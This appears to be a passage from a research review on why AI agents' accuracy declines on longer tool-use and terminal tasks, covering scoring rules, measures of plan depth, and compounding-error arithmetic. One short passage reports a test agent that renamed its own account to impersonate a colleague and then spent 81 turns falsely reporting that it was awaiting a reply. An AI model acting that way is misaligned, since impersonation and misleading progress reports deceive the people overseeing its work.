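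Output limits don't fully explain the collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. Most models collapsed before nine disks, where the list would take only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit. That could explain an unfinished list, but not a wrong move in the middle of one, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first error with ten disks, at around move 100.

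*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached. The model still ran into trouble at about eight disks. A pair of models taking turns began to struggle at four disks, usually because they moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

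Exact-match scoring requires hundreds of moves to all be right, which might by itself explain the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 97% accuracy, a constant success rate per move would give about 61% with nine disks; if it means 90%, it would give about 18%. The Apple team ran each model only 25 times per puzzle size, too few to distinguish 97% from 90%. The position of the first error is more informative. Claude made about 100 correct moves before its first error with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. If the success rate per move were constant, the first error should come no earlier in the larger puzzle.

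Lawsen's result with programs is compatible with a real failure, because a model can know the method and still be unable to carry out hundreds of moves one by one. Shojaee and colleagues found that even giving models the algorithm didn't help, which also suggests that the difficulty lay in carrying it out. In tool use, too, Patel and colleagues found that models did better on long chains when they wrote one program instead of making every call separately.

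The objection about unsolvable puzzles is much stronger. When tested only on solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, which can take 200 moves. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs in a three-person boat. The Apple team notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes just 11 moves, so the impossible cases don't explain its whole decline. But Gemini had little trouble with puzzles of that kind, so Claude's failure reflects a weakness of particular models. Most of the Tower of Hanoi result therefore stands, but the River Crossing curve provides very little evidence about the effect of length.

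### Separating scoring from failure

To tell how much of a fall comes from the scoring, one has to score the same plans in two ways at each length. Let E_d be the share of plans of length d that pass exact match, and O_d the share that pass an outcome check. The fall in exact match from length 1 to length d is then

E₁ − E_d = (O₁ − O_d) + [(O_d − E_d) − (O₁ − E₁)]

The part in round brackets is the fall in the share of plans that work. The part in square brackets is the growth in the gap between the two scores, which comes from the scoring rule. Suppose that as plans grow from one call to four, exact match falls from 95% to 55% and the outcome-check score falls from 97% to 75%. Then 22 points of the 40-point fall in exact match come from plans that fail, and 18 come from the scoring rule. Any errors in the outcome check will also affect this split.

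On the evidence so far, exact-match scoring probably accounts for little of the fall on chains of dependent calls with precise arguments, which usually have only one correct plan. It could account for much of the fall on plans with several branches, vague requests, and tools that take free text. DisasterBench consists mostly of chains, so most of its fall in accuracy is probably real, but nobody can calculate how much is due to scoring without running the tools.

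An outcome check still doesn't show whether a model gets worse at each step or just has more steps to get right. Measuring this requires a finer score, such as the share of steps that are right among plans with no earlier error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends using a continuous score where possible and grouping tasks by difficulty, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce an apparent threshold that neither group shows. If the four-call tasks in a benchmark also involve more confusing tools than the one-call tasks, changing the scoring rule won't separate the effect of length from the effect of the tools.

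## What plan depth measures

Before researchers can separate the effect of length from other causes of failure, they have to decide what to count. Papers on tool use apply words like "depth", "length" and "horizon" to at least five quantities:

- the number of calls in the plan
- the longest path through its dependency graph
- the number of calls in the shortest plan that would work
- the number of turns a model happens to take
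- the number of turns that no model could avoid, because it has to read one result before it can choose the next action

These often rise together, but they can also rank the same tasks in opposite orders.

### Calls and dependencies

Three example plans have ten calls each. In a star, nine independent lookups feed one call that compares their results. In a chain, every call after the first needs the output of the one before it. In a mixed plan, three separate chains of three calls feed a final call. The table also includes a shorter chain for comparison.

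| Plan | Number of calls | Dependency depth | Average breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-call star | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Ten-call mixed plan | 10 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Ten-call chain | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Six-call chain | 6 | 5 | 1 |

If difficulty increases with the number of calls, the six-call chain should be the easiest of the four plans. If it increases with dependency depth instead, the star should be the easiest, and the six-call chain should be harder than every plan except the ten-call chain.

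Otani and colleagues measure a plan's average breadth by dividing its total number of calls by the number on its longest path. They tested four models on about 3,000 questions and estimated the effects of depth and breadth together. Both generally lowered accuracy. On questions about a structured database, an increase of one standard deviation in depth roughly halved GPT-4.1-mini's odds of success when it planned in advance, and the same increase in breadth cut them by about a third. On bundles of questions about Wikipedia articles, breadth lowered accuracy more than depth did for all four models. This may partly reflect the design of the bundles, which combined up to five questions to vary breadth.

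Dependency depth alone can underestimate the difficulty of a wide plan. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) reports that plans with parallel branches were harder than straight chains. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) vary dependency depth while keeping the number of calls fixed to isolate the effect of dependencies.

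Other benchmarks mix up the two quantities. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) reports that 24 models averaged 39% on tasks needing one or two tools, 23% on those needing three or four, and 13% on those needing five or more. It attributes the fall to longer dependency chains, but it groups tasks by number of tools, so five independent lookups would count as a long chain.

DisasterBench defines "depth" as the number of steps, so it also groups chains together with branching plans. This does little harm because most of its tasks are chains, where dependency depth is always one less than the number of steps.

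Even the number of calls is ambiguous when a model can write scripts. Anthropic's *programmatic tool calling* guide gives the example of checking whether 20 employees stayed within budget. A model could make 20 requests, or write one script that does all 20 lookups and returns only the employees who overspent. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) counts a call inside a loop once, however often the loop runs, so by that rule the script might contain a single call.

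*PlanBench-XL* groups its tasks by the length of the shortest valid solution, which depends on the tools available. If a developer adds a tool that does two jobs, the shortest solution may be one step shorter even though the user wants the same thing.

### The turns a model happens to take

A turn is one reply from the model, including any calls or commands, followed by their results. Many benchmarks measure length in turns, but the count varies greatly between models. *AgentCompass* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one set of programming problems, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 19 turns per task and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 100.

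The harness, the software that passes commands and results between the model and its tools, also affects the number of turns. In *OfficePrism* (2026), the median ranged from 7.3 to 19.5 turns, depending on the harness and the interface to the tools.

Failure can also add turns. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns, none of which the task required, reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the one a run produces, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

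The number of turns in successful runs can still give a rough ranking of tasks, at least for similar models in the same harness. In *OfficePrism*, tasks at the highest of three levels of structural complexity took more turns than tasks at the middle level in all 124 combinations of model and setup. *Fara-1.5* (2026) tested a computer-use model at three sizes and found that, on tasks all three could solve, successful runs had similar lengths at every size. Turn counts are much less useful for comparing one benchmark with another.

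Token counts have the same limitation. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes its 20 software tasks as very long because attempts used an average of 27.2 million tokens. That average is a good guide to what the attempts cost, but it doesn't show how many tokens the tasks needed.

### Work and depth

Huang, Hua and colleagues (November 2026) proposed a way to separate what a task demands from what a model happens to do in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* They study terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands into a computer, reads the output and decides what to type next. One turn can contain many commands, or a script with loops and branches. A program called a verifier checks whether the computer ended up in the right state, so these tests use outcome checks, not exact match.

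Huang and colleagues describe each task by two quantities, which they take from parallel computing. Work is the smallest number of lines of commands that would complete the task if the agent knew the exact state of the computer at the start. Depth is the number of turns that have to happen one after another because the agent can't choose the next commands until it has read the last output. In symbols, depth is

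D* = min_π max_e n_π(e)

Here π is a strategy for choosing commands from what the agent has seen, e is a possible starting state of the computer, and n_π(e) is the number of turns the strategy needs from that state. The possible states differ in details that the instructions leave open, such as software versions, default settings and the contents of files. Taking the maximum over these states prevents a lucky guess from lowering the depth. A strategy that assumes the right version of a program may finish in one turn, but it must also succeed with the other versions. Exploring the computer and recovering from errors add to depth but not to work, because an agent that knew the starting state would need to do neither.

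Theorists count rounds in a similar way. *Unconstrained Submodular Maximization with Constant Adaptive Complexity* (2018) defines an algorithm's adaptive complexity as the minimum number of sequential rounds it needs when it can make many independent queries in each round.

Dependency depth is different from the number of turns a task requires. The flood plan has a dependency depth of 3, but a model that understood the four tools could write one script that runs them all and passes each output to the next tool, without looking at any result in between. No tool in DisasterBench returns a result, so every task requires only one turn.

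Huang and colleagues can't calculate D* directly because they can't try every strategy. They estimate it by turn-capped evaluation:

1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempts the task twice with no stated cap, although the harness stops any run after 150 turns. If both attempts fail, the task gets no estimate.
2. Otherwise, the model tries again under caps of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns, starting with the lowest, with up to two attempts at each. The instructions state the cap, and the harness stops the run when the model reaches it. Caps at or above the number of turns in its shortest successful uncapped run count as passed.
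3. A second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, tries the caps below the first model's result.
4. The smallest cap that either model passes is the estimate, D.

The estimate is coarse at the upper end. A D of 40 means that some run passed within 40 turns and none passed with a cap of 20, so the true figure for these models could be anywhere from 21 to 40. Work is easier to estimate because it is the number of lines in the reference solution, excluding blank lines and comments.

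### The audit of six datasets

Huang and colleagues applied this method to 734 tasks from six datasets. Programs or language models generated four of the datasets (TMax, FACET, SETA and RST), and people wrote or reviewed the other two (Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TerminalWorld-Verified). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 401 of the tasks. The last three columns of the table show medians over solved tasks, and the last row covers a new set of tasks from the same study.

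| Dataset | Tasks sampled | Tasks solved | Solved tasks with D ≤ 3 | D | Turns without a cap | Lines of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 100 | 94 | 100% | 1 | 5 | 58 |
| FACET | 210 | 53 | 92% | 2 | 7 | 204 |
| SETA | 100 | 91 | 98% | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| RST | 200 | 58 | 79% | 2 | 7 | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 | 37 | 89% | 1 | 8 | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 85 | 68 | 90% | 1 | 9 | 11 |
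| New tasks | 105 | 54 | 0% | 40 | 45 | 315 |

DeepSeek solved 296 synthetic tasks, 278 (94%) of them within three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten of the solved tasks took a single turn, so the model wrote every command without reading any output. The TMax paper reports an average of 16.3 turns per task.

The human-made datasets are hardly deeper than the synthetic ones. About 10% of their solved tasks needed a cap of five or more, compared with 6% of synthetic tasks. They differ much more in the amount of work, with a median of 68 lines for synthetic tasks and 17 for human-made ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that automatic generation has mostly added work rather than depth.

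A task with a D of 1 isn't necessarily easy. On these tasks, the model wrote about twice as many tokens when limited to one turn as when it had no turn limit. With only one turn, it had to work out in advance what it would otherwise have checked by looking.

### Whether deeper tasks are harder

To test whether depth predicts difficulty, Huang and colleagues compared D with other models' published success rates on the two human-made datasets. They used a rank partial correlation, which ranks the tasks on each quantity, removes the linear effect of work, and correlates what remains. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means deeper tasks have lower success rates.

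The correlation was −0.31 over the 105 solved tasks and −0.49 on Terminal-Bench alone. With depth controlled for, the number of turns DeepSeek took without a cap had no clear relation to success rates (+0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to +0.26). The task writers' difficulty ratings agreed fairly well with D. Nine of the 11 Terminal-Bench tasks they rated hard needed at least two turns, compared with eight of the other 28.

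A correlation of −0.31 is modest, accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in ranks that remains after removing the effect of work. About 90% of these tasks have a D of 3 or less, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between tasks that need one turn and tasks that need two or three, and provides little evidence about the difference between 10 turns and 40.

Depth also seems to matter mainly in combination with work. Huang and colleagues split the tasks into four groups by depth and work. Tasks with both a D of at least 2 and more work than the median had lower success rates than the other three groups, which had about the same rates as each other.

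The analysis risks circularity because D depends on whether a model passes. If a task is hard for DeepSeek for a reason unrelated to plan depth, the model may fail both attempts at a cap that was large enough, which raises D. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that DeepSeek had solved in both of its uncapped runs. The correlation on the human-made datasets strengthened to −0.43, so such failures probably didn't create it.

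### A set of deeper tasks

Huang and colleagues also built 105 new tasks meant to require both more work and more depth. An agent explored a real software environment and carried out one part of a task before writing the instructions for that part. It then wrote the next part starting from the state the previous part had left. Most tasks have six parts, and the model under test receives them one at a time.

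Each part contains at least one step where the usual approach goes wrong, and the model can only discover this by running the commands. In one task, the model has to make a plugin for private network connections work with a newer version of another program. Copying the plugin file into the new version's directory appears to succeed, but the program looks for plugins elsewhere, so the model has to load the file by its full path to find out whether it works.

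Of the 54 new tasks that DeepSeek solved during the measurement, 44 had a D of 40 or more. Since each part takes at least one turn, delivering tasks in parts could explain a D of about six, but not 40. Huang and colleagues also checked this by merging the parts of 25 tasks into single instructions. D fell for eight of them, usually by one cap. Another eight passed at the same cap as before, and nine no longer passed within that cap.

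None of the six models they tested passed half of the new tasks:

| Model | Runs passed | Average share of parts completed | Average turns in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47% | 70% | 38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 69% | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40% | 64% | 53 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30% | 50% | 62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20% | 43% | 38 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17% | 38% | 43 |

The order of the top models depends on how unanswered tasks are scored. Claude's score leaves out 15 tasks on which it refused or returned nothing, and GPT-6.1 Sol's leaves out seven refusals. If those counted as failures, both models would score about 40%, level with DeepSeek. The test also didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so it doesn't show the best that models could do at the time.

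The low scores also don't show the effect of depth alone, because the new tasks involve far more work than most of the older ones, with instructions typically about 1,400 words long, and a single failed part ends the run.

### Where the measure strains

Scripts that branch on their own output are a difficult case. Suppose a setting has one of three possible values. A model could read the value in one turn and act on it in the next, or it could write a script that checks the value and handles all three cases. By Huang and colleagues' definition, the script takes one turn, so this dependency adds no depth. But a script can branch only on outcomes that the model wrote into it, so an unfamiliar error message still needs another turn.

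Small artificial tasks were used to test whether a long dependency path requires many turns. In one kind, each of ten steps needed the previous step's answer, but a plain file listed all the steps from the start. In a control task, each step's answer was the key to decrypt the next step's instructions. With a cap of three turns, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash passed all 12 of their runs on the ten-step chains and on similar tasks with independent steps. No model passed a six-step version of the encrypted task. A long dependency path therefore needs few turns if the model can see all of it in advance.

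DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an older model, failed every run on the unencrypted tasks because it kept working through the steps one or two turns at a time. Measuring depth with that model would have made the same tasks look much deeper. Even with two good models, the estimates depend on which models are used. GLM-5.3-Flash lowered the estimate on 40 of the 160 existing tasks it tried. Of the 40 tasks that DeepSeek alone had placed at a depth of 5 or more, 11 dropped below 5. A third model could lower the estimates further but not raise them, and future models that know more about old software versions and their quirks could also lower them.

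The estimate can also be too low. D* requires a strategy that works for every possible starting state, but the models face only one, and they may guess its details correctly.

Some of the measured depth also comes from the harness, which cuts long outputs to 10,000 bytes and waits at most 60 seconds for a command before returning control to the model. In the few deep tasks from the human-made datasets, models spent some of their turns reading long outputs or waiting for slow commands. A harness with higher limits might make those tasks shallower.

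Tasks that no model solves are a bigger problem for the audit because they get no estimate. This excludes 333 of the 734 existing tasks, including more than half of the synthetic ones. The 94% figure therefore describes only the synthetic tasks that DeepSeek could solve, and some of the deepest tasks may be among those it couldn't. Huang and colleagues found that runs on the existing datasets averaged only 6 to 13 turns, even with unsolved tasks included. This is weak evidence that the unsolved tasks are shallow, since a model can give up early on a task that needs 40 turns.

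### Choosing a measure

When a model writes its whole plan in advance and the scorer uses exact match, the number of calls is the natural measure, because every call adds fields that can be wrong. This makes it a sensible choice for DisasterBench, even if "depth" is a misleading name for it. To test whether passing data between calls causes errors, researchers should vary dependency depth and keep the number of calls fixed. For tasks with many correct plans, the length of the shortest valid solution is a better measure.

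Turns and tokens help estimate what a particular model will cost in a particular harness. Turn-capped depth is the best of the five for testing whether an agent can keep adjusting to what it finds, as long as researchers also report the amount of work, the models and caps they used, and how many tasks got no estimate.

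## What compounding of errors predicts

Even a model that is equally accurate at every step should get fewer long plans right than short ones. Simple arithmetic gives the size of this drop, and any further drop needs another explanation.

### The product rule

Suppose a model attempts many tasks like the flood plan. It gets step 0 right 98% of the time. Among the plans that are right so far, it gets step 1 right only 90% of the time, because it sometimes forgets the conversion. It then gets step 2 right 95% of the time and step 3 97% of the time. Out of 100 plans, about 98 are still right after step 0, 88 after step 1, 84 after step 2 and 81 after step 3. Multiplying the four rates gives the accuracy for the whole plan:

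0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.81

Each of these rates is a step accuracy, the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right. If A_d is the accuracy on plans of d steps and pᵢ is the accuracy of the i-th step, then

A_d = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_d

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any model on any tasks. It doesn't assume that errors are independent, because each step accuracy already takes the earlier steps into account. (Exact match also requires the model to stop at the right point, which strictly speaking adds one more factor.)

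The product rule alone predicts nothing, since the step accuracies could be anything. If they all equal p, the rule gives the geometric prediction, A_d = p^d.

| Step accuracy | 1 step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | Length at which half of plans succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 35% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 60% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 95% | 693 |

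The last column comes from setting p^d equal to 0.5. Taking logarithms gives d × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so

d = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the longest plan a model can complete at least half the time has roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps, where 1 − p is the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles this length. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% improves accuracy on one-step tasks by only 0.9 percentage points, but it makes the feasible plans ten times as long.

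Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula for any target success rate. They argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A model with 50% step accuracy completes a one-step task half the time. To complete tasks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps half the time, it needs step accuracies of 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, so each doubling of task length takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last.

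The same sensitivity makes the formula hard to use. It predicts that half of plans succeed at a length of 34 steps when step accuracy is 98%, and at 69 steps when it is 99%. A one-point error in measuring step accuracy can therefore double or halve the predicted length.

The geometric prediction is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of accuracy falls by the same amount with each step. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes the hypothesis that an ideal reasoning model's accuracy should follow such a line as questions need more basic steps. It starts with two independent questions. A model that gets one right 80% of the time and the other 70% should get both right 56% of the time.

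*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out the conditions for multiplying success rates this way. The model must be as accurate on each problem inside the combined task as it is on that problem alone, and success on one must not affect the odds on the other. The rates must also come from single attempts. For example, if a model solves each of two problems half the time, it solves both in a single run a quarter of the time, so with two runs it has a 44% chance of completing the combined task at least once. Multiplying the two-attempt rates for the separate problems, which are 75% each, would give 56% instead.

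For tool-use plans, the geometric prediction has four premises:

- every step is needed
- all steps are equally hard
- success so far doesn't change the odds of success at the next step
- the model can't repair an error

DisasterBench guarantees that every step is needed and that the model can't repair an error, but whether step accuracy is constant depends on the model and the tasks.

### The argument in *Faith and Fate*

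Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known theoretical statement of the compounding argument in *Faith and Fate*. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on long multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. On three-digit by three-digit multiplication, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems got larger.

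They then proved two results about why this might happen. In both, ε is the probability of an error on one step.

The first result covers n independent steps whose answers the model combines without error. Let c be an upper limit on the chance that a wrong set of step answers still leads to the right final answer. The probability of success is then less than

(1 − ε)ⁿ + c × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

The second result covers steps that feed into one another. Let sₙ be the probability of being right after n steps, and let c now be an upper limit on the chance of getting back to the right value after an error. Then

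sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁)

The first term covers runs that were right and stayed right, and the second covers runs that were wrong and recovered. As n grows, the upper limit on success approaches c / (c + ε). With a 1% error rate and a 0.1% chance of recovery, that is about 9%. If recovery is impossible, the limit is zero and the bound becomes the geometric prediction. (The main text says that the probability of a wrong answer "decreases" with length, but the proofs show that it rises.)

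These results depend on ε staying the same at every length and on c being small. Dziri and colleagues justify a small c by arguing that a model working from a wrong value would get back to the right one only by chance. The proofs aren't specific to language models and apply equally to a person who makes occasional slips in long multiplication without checking the work. They therefore show what follows from a given error rate, but not how high a model's error rate has to be.

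Error rates have since proved much lower on some tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then asked for the sum of the numbers for a given series of words. They measured the longest series each model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, could handle at most six words, while GPT-5 handled 2,176. If GPT-5's step accuracy was constant, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. However, adding numbers is an unusually simple task, and the model doesn't have to add them in order.

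Even a low error rate eventually leads to failure if it stays constant. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) calls collapse on long enough tasks a mathematical certainty because no model tested had perfect step accuracy. This is right if step accuracy stays below some fixed value under 100%, but not if it approaches 100% quickly enough as the plan goes on. For example, if the chance of error is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, more than half of plans succeed at any length. Real models may never behave like this, but only measuring their accuracy at each step can show whether they do.

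A similar argument, about tokens rather than task steps, holds that if every token has some chance of being wrong, long outputs are almost sure to contain an error. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", and Sinha and colleagues trace their own simplifying assumptions to that talk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that only about 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become more predictable as the text goes on.

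If each of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of error, only 37% of outputs are free of errors, but if just 50 to 100 of the tokens carry that risk, 90 to 95% are. The argument that few tokens carry risk is less persuasive for tool-use plans measured in calls, because a plan of ten calls contains ten separate choices of tool, all of which matter.

The assumption that errors are almost never repaired has also weakened, since models can now check their work or respond to error messages. Even older models could reach the right answer despite mistakes. Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from the training examples, and found at least one error in the steps behind 82.3% of the correct answers. They suspect that the models had memorized some of the answers. Multiplying step accuracies would have badly underestimated how often the final answer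 was right. The geometric prediction therefore fits exact-match scoring much better than checks of the final outcome.

### Unequal steps and unequal tasks

When some steps in a plan are harder than others, the product of the step accuracies is lower than it would be if every step had the average accuracy. Four steps at 90% each give a whole-plan accuracy of 65.6%. If two steps are at 100% and two at 80%, the average is still 90%, but whole-plan accuracy is 64%. With three at 100% and one at 60%, it is 60%. The effect is usually small unless one step is much harder than the rest.

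Differences between tasks work in the opposite direction. Suppose that half the tasks in a benchmark are easy, with a step accuracy of 100%, and half are hard, with a step accuracy of 80%. The average is 90% again, but now accuracy on four-step plans is

(1.00⁴ + 0.80⁴) / 2 = 70.5%

At ten steps, accuracy is 55%, compared with the 35% predicted from the average per-step accuracy. It is higher because the easy plans never fail, even though most of the hard ones have failed by then.

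This can make a model appear to improve as it works, even though the hazard is constant for each task. In the example, 10% of plans fail at the first step. Of the plans that get through ten steps, only about 2% fail at the eleventh, because nearly all the remaining plans are easy.

The same problem may explain some puzzling numbers in Mittal's study. She reports a mean step accuracy of 61% and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2%. Averaging separate curves could produce numbers like hers, because a few combinations of model and task with near-perfect step accuracy would keep the average up on long tasks, where the others almost always fail.

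Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the geometric prediction to time instead of steps, measuring a task's length by how long a human would need to do it. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate has a half-life, and doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks should complete 25% of two-hour tasks. Ord offered this as a baseline for detecting deviations, not as an exact law.

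The baseline predicts that, for any constant hazard, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is ln(0.5) / ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, found a ratio of four to six. The success rate therefore starts to fall earlier than a constant hazard predicts, and then falls more gradually.

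Ord later concluded from curves like these that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't establish this. For the type of curve that METR fits to its data, a mix of tasks with different but constant hazards can produce the same curve whenever the 80% length is at most a quarter of the 50% length. METR's data meet this condition, since the 50% lengths are four to six times the 80% lengths. Hazards that rise within each task could also produce the curve if the tasks differ enough.

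Repeated attempts at the same task give better evidence of how much tasks differ. If some tasks are easy for a model and others nearly impossible, attempts at any one task should mostly have the same result. Zhao cites Drew Nguyen and William Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases in METR's data, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed. They would expect about 60% if the attempts were independent. The tasks evidently differ a lot in ways that their length doesn't capture.

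### Errors that come together

Errors in different steps often share a cause. A model that misunderstands a request may get several steps wrong, and a confusing tool description may cause errors wherever the tool appears. As with errors in the fields of a single step, shared causes make whole-plan success more likely if the error rate at each step stays the same.

Suppose each of four steps is wrong in 10% of all plans:

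| How the errors fall | Plans with no errors |
|---|---|
| All four errors always occur in the same plans | 90% |
| Errors are independent | 65.6% |
| No plan ever contains more than one error | 60% |

When errors cluster, more of them fall in plans that have already failed, which leaves more of the other plans free of errors. Shared causes therefore can't by themselves push accuracy below the geometric prediction. Accuracy could fall below it if errors were spread across plans more evenly than chance would spread them, but it's hard to see why they would be.

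One error can lead to others. When Dziri and colleagues examined the models' working, they usually found more steps that were wrong because of an earlier error than steps that were wrong in their own right. These later errors don't explain low exact-match accuracy, because the first error already reduces a plan's score to 0. They do matter for outcome checks, where the model might otherwise have recovered.

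Accuracy falls below the geometric prediction only if the model is more likely to make its *first* mistake at a typical step of a long plan than on a one-step task. This could happen because long plans contain harder steps, because having more to keep track of makes every step harder, or because the model gets worse as it goes.

### How far accuracy falls below the prediction

The excess decline is how far accuracy falls below the geometric prediction made from one-step tasks. Chen and colleagues describe Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy on DisasterBench's one-call tasks only as near-perfect. If it was 98%, compounding predicts 0.98⁴, or 92%, for four calls, a fall of about 6 points. Gemini got 53 to 61%, so the excess decline would be 31 to 39 points. A constant step accuracy would have to be between 85 and 88% to match the four-call results.

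The estimate is uncertain because there are only 35 one-call tasks. If Gemini got 34 of them right, its true accuracy on such tasks could plausibly be as low as 85%, in which case compounding alone would predict 52% at four calls. The best guess is still that accuracy falls much more than compounding predicts, but the benchmark is too small to rule out compounding as the only cause.

Accuracy on the one-call tasks is also a poor estimate of per-step accuracy in longer plans. The one-call tasks cover only 21 of the 26 tools, and all their inputs come from the user, so the model never has to refer to the output of an earlier step. Even if every step in a four-call plan had the same accuracy, that accuracy could be well below 98%.

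Results on PhysTool-Bench, the test with pictures of physical tools, fit the geometric prediction much better. The predictions below start from Gemini 3.1 Pro's steady success rate of about 56% on the first tool.

| Tools | Geometric prediction from 56% | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| First two of two | 31% | 34.5% |
| First three of four or more | 18% | under 20% |
| All of six or more | 3% or less | 0.5% |

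Step accuracy also doesn't seem to drop at the second tool. Across the benchmark, Gemini got the first two tools right 33.4% of the time, so when it got the first right, it got the second right about 60% of the time.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse in accuracy on longer tasks to the model's failure to keep the whole plan consistent. But compounding errors alone would explain most of the collapse, since they would lower accuracy from 31% to 3%. The remaining gap at six or more tools may be real, but that group includes longer tasks, for which predicted accuracy is even lower (only 1% at eight tools). First-tool success is also an imperfect basis for these predictions, because exact match penalizes unnecessary tools too.

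Mittal tested the shape of the curve more directly, with nine models on four kinds of artificial task. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. This support is limited because the only alternatives were a straight line and a sudden threshold, so a curve that fell somewhat faster than the geometric one could still have counted as geometric.

One of her tasks requires real tool calls to follow a hidden chain, where the model can discover each link only by inspecting the one before. Under the geometric prediction, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B, an open Alibaba model, succeeded every time at two and four steps and 87% of the time at eight. That predicts 76% at 16 steps, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% at eight steps to 27% at 16, compared with a predicted 45%. The percentages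 suggest about 15 runs at each length, so the DeepSeek gap could be chance, but the Qwen gap is much too large for that.

Accuracy on chains of mathematics problems also declines more than compounding predicts. *R-Horizon* (2025) reports that models' actual accuracy fell further below their theoretical accuracy as the number of linked problems grew. Most errors were in solving the problems themselves, and relatively few were in passing a result from one problem to the next.

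*h1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason over longer chains, calls the geometric prediction "overly optimistic" for this kind of task. It adds the probability that the model's record of intermediate values is still correct at each step. In the DisasterBench example, an additional 15% chance of failure at each of the last three steps would lower the predicted 92% to 57%. A small problem at each step could therefore account for the excess failures, but this calculation doesn't show that record-keeping is the cause.

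The clearest evidence that accuracy falls faster than compounding errors predict comes from tasks in which every step is the same. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, without tools. They also tested addition and a form of multiplication from quantum mechanics. Accuracy fell faster than the geometric prediction on all 19 curves. It stayed high at first and then dropped steeply, at lengths from 7 to 344 depending on the model and task.

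Hou and colleagues fit these curves with a per-letter error rate that grows with the length of the string. Suppose the rate is 0.1% for a one-letter string and is multiplied by 1.05 for each letter added. Accuracy is then 95% at 20 letters, 58% at 50 and almost zero at 100. A constant rate of 0.1% would give 98%, 95% and 90%. Several other curves with a steep drop fit the data about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the finding that the error rate grows.

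They interpret the result as a sign that errors at different positions affect one another. But if errors merely clustered, more strings would be error-free, not fewer. The models must have become less accurate on each letter as the strings got longer. No letter in the task depends on any other, so an excess decline can occur even when steps don't depend on one another.

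## What dependencies between steps add

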